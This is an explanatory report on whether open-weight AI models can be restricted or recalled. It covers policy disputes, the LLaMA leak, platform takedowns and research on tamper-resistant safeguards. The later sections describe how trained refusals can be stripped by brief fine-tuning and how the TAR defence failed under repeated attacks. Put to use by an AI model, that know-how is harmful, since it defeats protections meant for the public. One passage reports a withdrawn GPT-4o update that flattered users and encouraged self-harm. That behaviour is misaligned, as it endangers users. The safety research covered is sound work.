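# Whether open-weight AI models can be restricted, and whether they do more harm than good

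## What are open weights, and what exactly is in dispute?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts while the model works through vast amounts of text, until it can predict and then write humanlike prose. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are a file that is easy to copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the latest round of this debate in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model takes far more hardware than storing it.

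Such releases raise two disputed questions. The first is whether a developer or a government can restrict who gets the weights and what recipients do with them. The second is whether publishing the weights leaves society worse off than keeping them private.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Customers send text through an app or a programming interface and get text back. The developer can block a request, watch for abuse, close an account or quickly switch to a safer version. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so someone who has the weights can run the model without them.

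*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, describes the consequences of releasing weights. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it or take it back. Because they run the model on their own or rented machines, they don't have to share their data with the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks but also gives fraudsters the same privacy.

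People customise open-weight models mostly through fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A university group can use it to make a model better at a neglected language, and someone else can use it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. It doesn't require access to the other model's weights, so it works on closed models too. The technique is common and mostly uncontroversial. The dispute is over companies that use it on a competitor's model, in bulk and through fake accounts.

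Open weights are also different from open source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A fully open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training for outsiders to study and modify the whole system, but researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much disclosure that requires. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats code, documentation and data as separate layers that a developer can open to different degrees. Licences can also restrict how people use a model they are free to download. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, lets anyone download the model, but Willison notes that a business selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months.

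The weights are the layer that matters for misuse, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses their availability to decide whether a model is open at all. For claims about transparency, the other layers, such as the training data, matter too. The comparison with open-source software, which defenders of open weights often make, therefore holds only partly. A programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, and without the training data an outsider may not know what went into the model.

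### Two meanings of "impossible to restrict"

People on both sides say that nobody can control open weights, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. They have different controllers in mind.

Some people who say open weights can't be restricted mean that the developer can't restrict them. A company that publishes weights cannot rescind access or moderate use, as the NTIA put it. If the company later learns that the model is dangerous, it is too late to withdraw it. This is a reason not to release the weights, or at least to be very sure the model is safe first.

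The other group means governments. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also doubts that any single country's restrictions could contain them. MacCarthy does not accept this as a reason not to try. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, or run them on rented cloud servers, and US law applies to both. On this view, a ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, as they do with gun bans.

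Both groups start from the fact that copying a file is almost free, and both can be right. But the claim about governments has a weak and a strong form, which are often confused. The weak form is that no government can get weights back after release. Developers can't either, and if anything this is a reason to act early. The NTIA concluded that restrictions work best before a capability has appeared in any open-weight model. The strong form is that no government can prevent the release in the first place, because if one country stops its developers, a developer somewhere else will publish something comparable. Only the strong form is a reason to give up on restrictions. Whether it is true depends on how many organisations can build such a model, in how many countries, and how many of them want to release the weights.

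Whether open weights do more harm than good is a separate question from whether they can be restricted. A technology can be impossible to control and still do more good than harm, which is roughly how its defenders see strong encryption. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 as cases where the US government moved toward prohibition but never imposed an outright ban. These cases are precedents for backing off, but they provide little evidence about whether a ban would have worked or whether the harm would have justified one.

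The table shows what follows from each combination of answers.

| Can the developer control use after release? | Can governments prevent release or spread? | Does release do more harm than good? | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Governments block the release |
| No | Yes | No | Governments leave releases alone, or support them |
| No | No | Yes | Developers hold back voluntarily to gain time; governments work on defences and on international agreement |
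| No | No | No | Release; a ban would fail, and would serve no purpose if it worked |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Release only with the developer's controls in place |
| Yes | Either | No | Release |

The last two rows are mostly hypothetical for now, since they need protections that hold up against someone who has the weights. Anyone who accepts both meanings of "impossible to restrict" and also thinks release is harmful falls in the third row. That position is uncomfortable because it leaves no policy that can do more than delay or reduce the harm.

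The answers can also differ from model to model. A small image generator and a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) could belong in different rows, and the same model could move from one row to another as rivals catch up. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, builds on this idea by recommending tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Another possible answer to the question about harm is that nobody knows yet, which is the answer the US government gave in 2024.

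### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold weights. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it declined to publish the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI had at first simply withheld the full model and began to call this a "staged release" only in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the purpose was to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

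During that time, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version before it scored 6.72, a difference small enough to make OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

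Both meanings of "impossible to restrict" already applied to GPT-2. OpenAI released the model in stages because it could not undo a release. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own, and in November it conceded that motivated actors can build such models even if nobody releases one. It is hard to say whether spreading the release over nine months prevented any harm. GPT-2 was weak by later standards (Kimi K3 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters), so the episode showed more about how to stage a release than about whether doing so is worthwhile.

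Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. That October, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA published its report in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. It considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while keeping the ability to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

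The NTIA's test was marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. The agency also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. This position was reasonable for 2024, but the NTIA itself pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a release might appear only after the release. It added that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

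The NTIA named seven developers that published weights, none of them Chinese. Six months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American restrictions on advanced chips, released R1, an open-weight model for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek claimed that it rivalled the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes the episode to show that export controls and access restrictions cannot by themselves prevent highly capable models from emerging. One case may not be enough to show this, since we don't know how much further DeepSeek would have got without the controls. But it did make the strong form of the claim about governments much easier to believe. R1 also attracted users without being the best at everything, which Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, attributes to its being free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes.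 In August 2025 OpenAI published open-weight models again, under the name GPT-OSS. By the OECD's count, more than half of the commercially available foundation models that year had open weights.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. On the company's own benchmarks, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results put it close behind the best American models. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, which helps explain why a company would give such a model away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other firms distribute the model on their own hardware, while the developer can still sell access itself. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Willison found seven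 providers already offering the model through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

By then US officials had responded with what Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes as a coordinated signal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Beijing, meanwhile, was reportedly considering export limits of its own.

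### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that open weights create competition among developers and among sellers of chips and cloud services, and that customers who can run a model themselves don't depend on a single supplier. On safety, they write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many independent teams can examine and repair an open one.

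The letter also concedes that "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It therefore agrees with its opponents on the first column of the table. More surprisingly, it makes little of the claim about governments. It never argues that a ban would fail to stop the spread of weights, and comes closest when it warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Nearly all of its case is that openness does more good than harm. That case depends on evidence about benefits and harms, and the letter contains very little of it.

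In one passage, the letter defends distillation as a legitimate and widely used technique, and asks that the law target unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting other uses of the technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this the only surprising part of the letter.

The list of signatories began with 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and passed 270 by 3 August. Their commercial interests are fairly clear. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out the machines that open-weight models run on. Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash probably signed as customers who want cheap AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concluded that, in general, how a company makes money helps predict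 its position.

OpenAI and Google fit that rule less well. Their models are mostly closed, yet both signed the letter over the weekend after it was published. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. The letter does not commit its signatories to very much, since OpenAI could sign it that same week.

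Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this could happen whether or not the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one that nobody outside the Chinese state ever sees. He worries less about people misusing powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Here he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the file. But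 he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asks for three other measures. The first is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch and which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. The third is mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He accepts that this testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to it where biological weapons are concerned.

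Anthropic has large interests here too. It sells access to closed models at premium prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that investors valued it at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to list on the stock market. It also has a grievance. It accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web (2026), and the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The investor Bill Gurley read the missing signature as commercial strategy. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his aim. Still, two of his three measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while the third would bind Anthropic as well.

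In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It protested that the capability in question was widely available elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* pointed out that supporters of open weights make the same argument, that a restriction removes a capability only from those who obey it. The best defence of Anthropic, which the article also gives, is that selling access to a model you still control is different from publishing one that anyone can permanently alter.

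Both sides' motives are too mixed to settle the dispute, and their texts have more in common than the publicity suggested. Both sides oppose banning open weights as a category, accept that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and want targeted legal remedies for illicit distillation. They disagree about what to assume until there is evidence. The signatories hold that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants to settle the question by testing each model.

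MacCarthy, who also opposes a general ban, argues that mandatory reviews cannot be enforced unless the government can outlaw the particular open-weight models that fail them. Anyone who wants binding tests for these models therefore needs some way to keep a failed one out of circulation, which falls under the second column of the table.

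## Can weights be recalled or their spread limited once they are public?

Nobody has a reliable way to recall weights after people have downloaded them. A website can stop offering a model, which makes it harder to find, but downloaded copies keep working and their owners can share them again. The effect of removing a model therefore depends on how many would-be users give up when the easiest source disappears.

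### What a developer loses at release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart. Wider access, customisation and local use bring most of the benefits, but a developer that offers them can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want to keep frontier weights off public download sites. They note that the developer of a hosted model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy.

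A developer can monitor a hosted model because every request passes through its servers. But people run open-weight models on their own computers, on general cloud machines or through specialised hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that by default the developer sees none of this use. A specialised host knows which models it serves, so it could watch for abuse on the developer's behalf, but nobody can do that for a computer in someone's home, so the developer may never learn that it has a reason to act. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have the same problem measuring how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

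Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, which slows down anyone trying to automate fraud. Someone who downloads the model is limited only by their hardware, and can run more copies by adding more of it. Account bans don't work either, because running a downloaded model doesn't require an account. A developer can make people register before downloading, but any of them can share the file.

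A developer can update the safeguards on a hosted model for every customer at once. For an open-weight model, it can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. It can also publish a corrected version of the model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this works only if downstream users adopt it. Attackers won't, and even a careful business may put off the change because it has tested its product on the old version. Refusals trained into the weights are at least part of the file users download, though users can fine-tune them away.

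OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which had over 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and published a warning, but it could not have switched off existing copies.

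These powers protect people only when a developer uses them well. Researchers have also used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's refusals, although Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such an attack and cut the customer off. Withdrawing a model also hurts honest users, because scientists can't repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired. Still, a developer can publish private weights later but can't reverse that decision. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing the risk.

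### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model but lost control of it within about a week. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the company offered the weights on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. Someone on the forum 4chan then posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Others quickly put copies on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face.

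Meta responded with takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove one repository, adding that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. This was quite thorough for one website, but it did not affect the torrent. In June, two US senators complained in a letter that BitTorrent had made the full model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They called Meta's vetting of applicants minimal and wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread.

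Meta may not have tried very hard to contain the leak. It sent its notice to GitHub more than two weeks afterward, and the senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to the company's commercial success. Meta later made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, widely available. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a determined developer could achieve. But a determined developer would also have had no way to find everyone who had the file or make them delete it.

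### Downloads and derivatives

Most open-weight models spread through Hugging Face rather than through leaks. The site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most popular model family. By Alibaba's count, people downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google in 2026 and 227 million for Meta.

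These figures are hard to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also counted just over 3 billion downloads, but for about 1,500 language models from many developers, from November 2023 to March 2026. The two totals can't both be right unless they count different things. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, cautions that a download is only the retrieval of a file. The most downloaded model in Friedman's July 2026 sample, a small tool for comparing sentences, had 255 million downloads, or about twenty for every Hugging Face user. Presumably most of those came from automated systems fetching the same file repeatedly. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people hold a copy. This hardly matters for recall, since one surviving copy is enough for a model to start spreading again.

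Many of the copies are also modified. A model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging existing models is called a derivative. Alibaba claims that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Some derivatives are modified again, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of modification.

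Derivative models would complicate any recall, even among people who wanted to comply. Someone using a third-generation derivative may not know whose model it was based on, and the original developer doesn't know that the derivative exists. Hugging Face has a label for recording which model a derivative came from, but it is only useful when the uploader fills it in honestly.

### What it takes to store and run a copy

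The size of a model file follows from a simple formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The number of bits determines how precisely the file records each parameter. Developers often train models at 16 bits, and users can round the numbers to 8, 4 or fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the model somewhat less accurate. The table applies the formula to several models. The last column assumes a 1 gigabit per second connection, which many homes and offices have.

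| Model | Parameters | Bits | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| Medium-sized model | 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 7 minutes |
| The same, heavily compressed | 27 billion | 1 | 3.4 GB | 27 seconds |
| Largest LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |
| Kimi K3, if someone compressed it to 1 bit | 2.8 trillion | 1 | 350 GB | 47 minutes |

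The actual download of Kimi K3 is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because it keeps some parameters at higher precision. An ordinary person can still copy one of the most capable open-weight models in an afternoon.

To run a downloaded model, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on a laptop. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them would require 20 of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who have the expertise and can afford the computing power. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced their framework jointly with Z.AI, a company that publishes large open-weight models and benefits if readers accept this conclusion. The memory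 requirements do support that conclusion, at least for someone who has to buy the hardware.

However, nobody has to buy the hardware, because it can be rented. If one of these chips rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), 20 of them cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. That is a significant expense for a student but not for a criminal group that makes money from its attacks. Anyone content with the standard model can pay even less by sending requests to a company that hosts Kimi K3. Most people who want to misuse a very large model still have to do it on someone else's machines, where the company renting them out could notice, so the hardware argument is better understood as a claim about detecting misuse than about preventing it.

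Compression weakens the argument further. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 1 bit per parameter, which takes up 3.9 GB and runs on a laptop at about 44 tokens (word fragments) per second. Kimi K3 would still take up about 350 GB after the same compression, which is far too big for a laptop, although a few expensive workstations could hold it. Compression this severe usually reduces a model's ability, and a result for a medium-sized model doesn't show how well a model a hundred times larger would perform after it.

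The more serious problem is that later models do the same work with fewer parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Less than three years later, the largest LLaMA model had 65 billion, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 test tasks. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up 33 GB, which a high-end laptop can hold. If the pattern continues, the cost of hardware will keep a given ability from people with little money only until someone publishes a smaller model that has it.

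Expertise is only a temporary barrier. Fine-tuning a very large model takes skill and many chips, but once one person has done it, they can upload the result for others to use. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face in November.

### Licences and cloud companies

A licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who misuse the model. The written terms of Meta's Llama licence are fairly strict. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes that Meta can terminate the licence for any breach, after which the user must delete all copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing those that allow any use.

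Licences do constrain people who can be identified and have something to lose. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project whose software stops models from refusing requests, and the project removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled. That still leaves any copies held by other people. A fraudster who has already broken the criminal law is unlikely to delete a file because of a licence. Kapoor and colleagues consider use restrictions in general hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

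Companies that host models are in a better position than the developer because they can see requests. A host that serves Kimi K3 can log and filter requests and ban customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. Moonshot could ask its hosts to do this, but it would have to persuade each of them, and a customer who lost access at one could try another. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know who is paying, but they don't normally inspect what a customer installs, so they are less likely to notice a modified model.

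### What happened when platforms removed models

The largest known removal involved image models. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing them, announced a ban on models of real people. Most of these depicted female celebrities, and users often used them to make pornography. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, most of them small add-on files that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's likeness.

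Civitai had given uploaders brief notice before the deletions, and users spent that time copying the collection. Hundreds of them organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. The uploaders had given them bland names and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model's new location. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), whose data made the search possible, point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that other copies may survive on private computers or circulate through private channels.

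The ban made casual use harder but did much less to stop committed users. About one in ten of the deleted models had turned up on Hugging Face, and people could no longer come across them by browsing. But anyone who knew about the lookup site could find them easily, and the most popular models were probably the most likely to survive. A site could get a better result by deleting models before announcing the ban.

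Payment processors got Civitai to make a change that repeated press coverage of the abuse had not brought about. But they only have leverage over sites that need to take payments, not over hobbyists who share files for free.

Hugging Face was slower to act. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still up more than a week after 404 Media's report. When Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, the company removed some of the models but not all, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders. The lookup site could match models by hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to block exact copies. Determined uploaders would have got around this, because changing a file even slightly gives it a new hash, but the company could feasibly have done much more than it did.

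Hugging Face has roughly the powers of a closed developer over tools that run on its own cloud service, Spaces, because the requests go through its systems. But AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools would undress a woman in response to a plain six-word request. The company could have refused to run these tools, so these cases should not be blamed on the nature of open weights.

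Hosts are inconsistent when they do intervene. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader stayed up, including one with its refusals removed, and that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as such in July. Part of the difficulty is that Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, and a model that merely refuses less may have been made for another purpose. Inconsistency also makes political bias harder to rule out. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models imitating the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

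Hugging Face's staff also can't examine each new model closely before it goes public, because there are too many. The number of models on the site nearly doubled in 2025, an increase of roughly 2,700 a day. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malware that the security company HiddenLayer found in May 2026 in a repository posing as an OpenAI release. The repository had recorded over 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it. A dangerous model could spread as far as this malware did before anyone noticed it.

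Stricter moderation on Hugging Face would push some users to other sources. When Nvidia moved to buy Hugging Face in 2026, some open-source supporters worried that the new owner would remove models or change the terms. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, an anonymous post, promoted BitTorrent directories for model weights as a way around any such censorship. These directories are less convenient than Hugging Face, and most businesses would probably not use them, but someone looking for a model that Hugging Face had removed as dangerous would have more reason to try them.

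## Can protection be built into the weights themselves?

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a developer might try to publish weights that are of little use for the worst purposes, whoever holds them. This would make the last two rows of the opening table more than hypothetical. The protection wouldn't have to be perfect. Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and training time can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. A protection's value therefore depends on how much data and training time it takes to get around, and on who has those resources.

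### Why trained refusals are shallow

A chat model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the main training run, which uses trillions of tokens of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This second stage is short, and it mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, leaving the knowledge itself in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

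Someone who holds the weights can therefore remove the refusals with a little more training. Qi, Wei and colleagues report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a few steps can be enough, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues suggest that even attacks lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so removing refusals from a small model costs almost nothing. A very large model costs more, but one person can pay for the training and share the modified weights with everyone else.

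Honest users can also remove refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, even if the documents are harmless. Qi and colleagues distinguish this average-case problem from the worst-case problem of a deliberate attacker. A method that solves only the average-case problem is still worth having, as long as nobody relies on it to stop criminals.

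Refusals in closed models aren't reliable either. The safety group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals on many subjects) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the developers can still patch these models.

### Training against the attacker

One way to make a safeguard last is to attack it during training and reward the model for withstanding the attack. In its ideal form this is a minimax problem, in which the defender minimises the worst result that an attacker can achieve:

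min over θ of { max over a in A of H(a(θ)) + λ · R(θ) }

Here θ stands for the published weights and A for the set of attacks the attacker has the resources to carry out. An attack a turns the weights into a(θ), and H measures how much dangerous ability the altered model has. R measures how much ordinary ability the model loses because of the defence, and λ sets how much the defender cares about that loss. Without R, the defender could succeed by replacing the weights with random numbers.

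Nobody can solve this exactly, because there are too many possible attacks and trying each one means running a separate round of fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the maximum with an average over a sample of attacks. Its method, TAR, starts from a model whose dangerous knowledge an earlier technique has suppressed. TAR simulates short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each, measures how well they work, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks work less well. It repeats this 750 times, while a second term in the objective keeps the model close to its old behaviour on harmless text.

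What Tamirisa and colleagues measured after each simulated attack mattered a great deal. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt only the beginning of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain, so that it spread its predictions over many possible words.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best older method. However, TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR helped much less when the researchers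 used it to keep the model refusing harmful requests, rather than to suppress knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

An attacker can, however, repeat an attack and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, five times each with different random seeds. For each attack, the best of the five runs brought the biology score above 60%. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the reruns, so they were accurate, but they depended heavily on the random seed. Small changes to the attack settings or the training software also made a large difference, and another defence, RepNoise, failed in much the same way.

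An early version of TAR also scored about 25% on the standard biology test, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions, without any retraining. It had apparently kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. A corrected version no longer had this problem, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a test of grade-school mathematics, against 74.4% for the original model. Few developers would release a model that so few people would want to use.

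Qi and colleagues acknowledge that methods like TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better. Progress has been slow so far. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best last only several hundred training steps when outsiders test them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

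### What a durability test can show

The durability of a safeguard is the cost of the cheapest attack that defeats it:

D(θ) = min { cost(a) : H(a(θ)) ≥ h }

The threshold h is the level of dangerous ability that the defender wants to prevent. If an attack succeeds, D is at most the resources that attack used. If an attack fails, we learn only that this attack was not good enough, and one that uses fewer resources may still work. A safeguard that survives 26 attacks may therefore fail against the next one, and nobody can test every possible attack.

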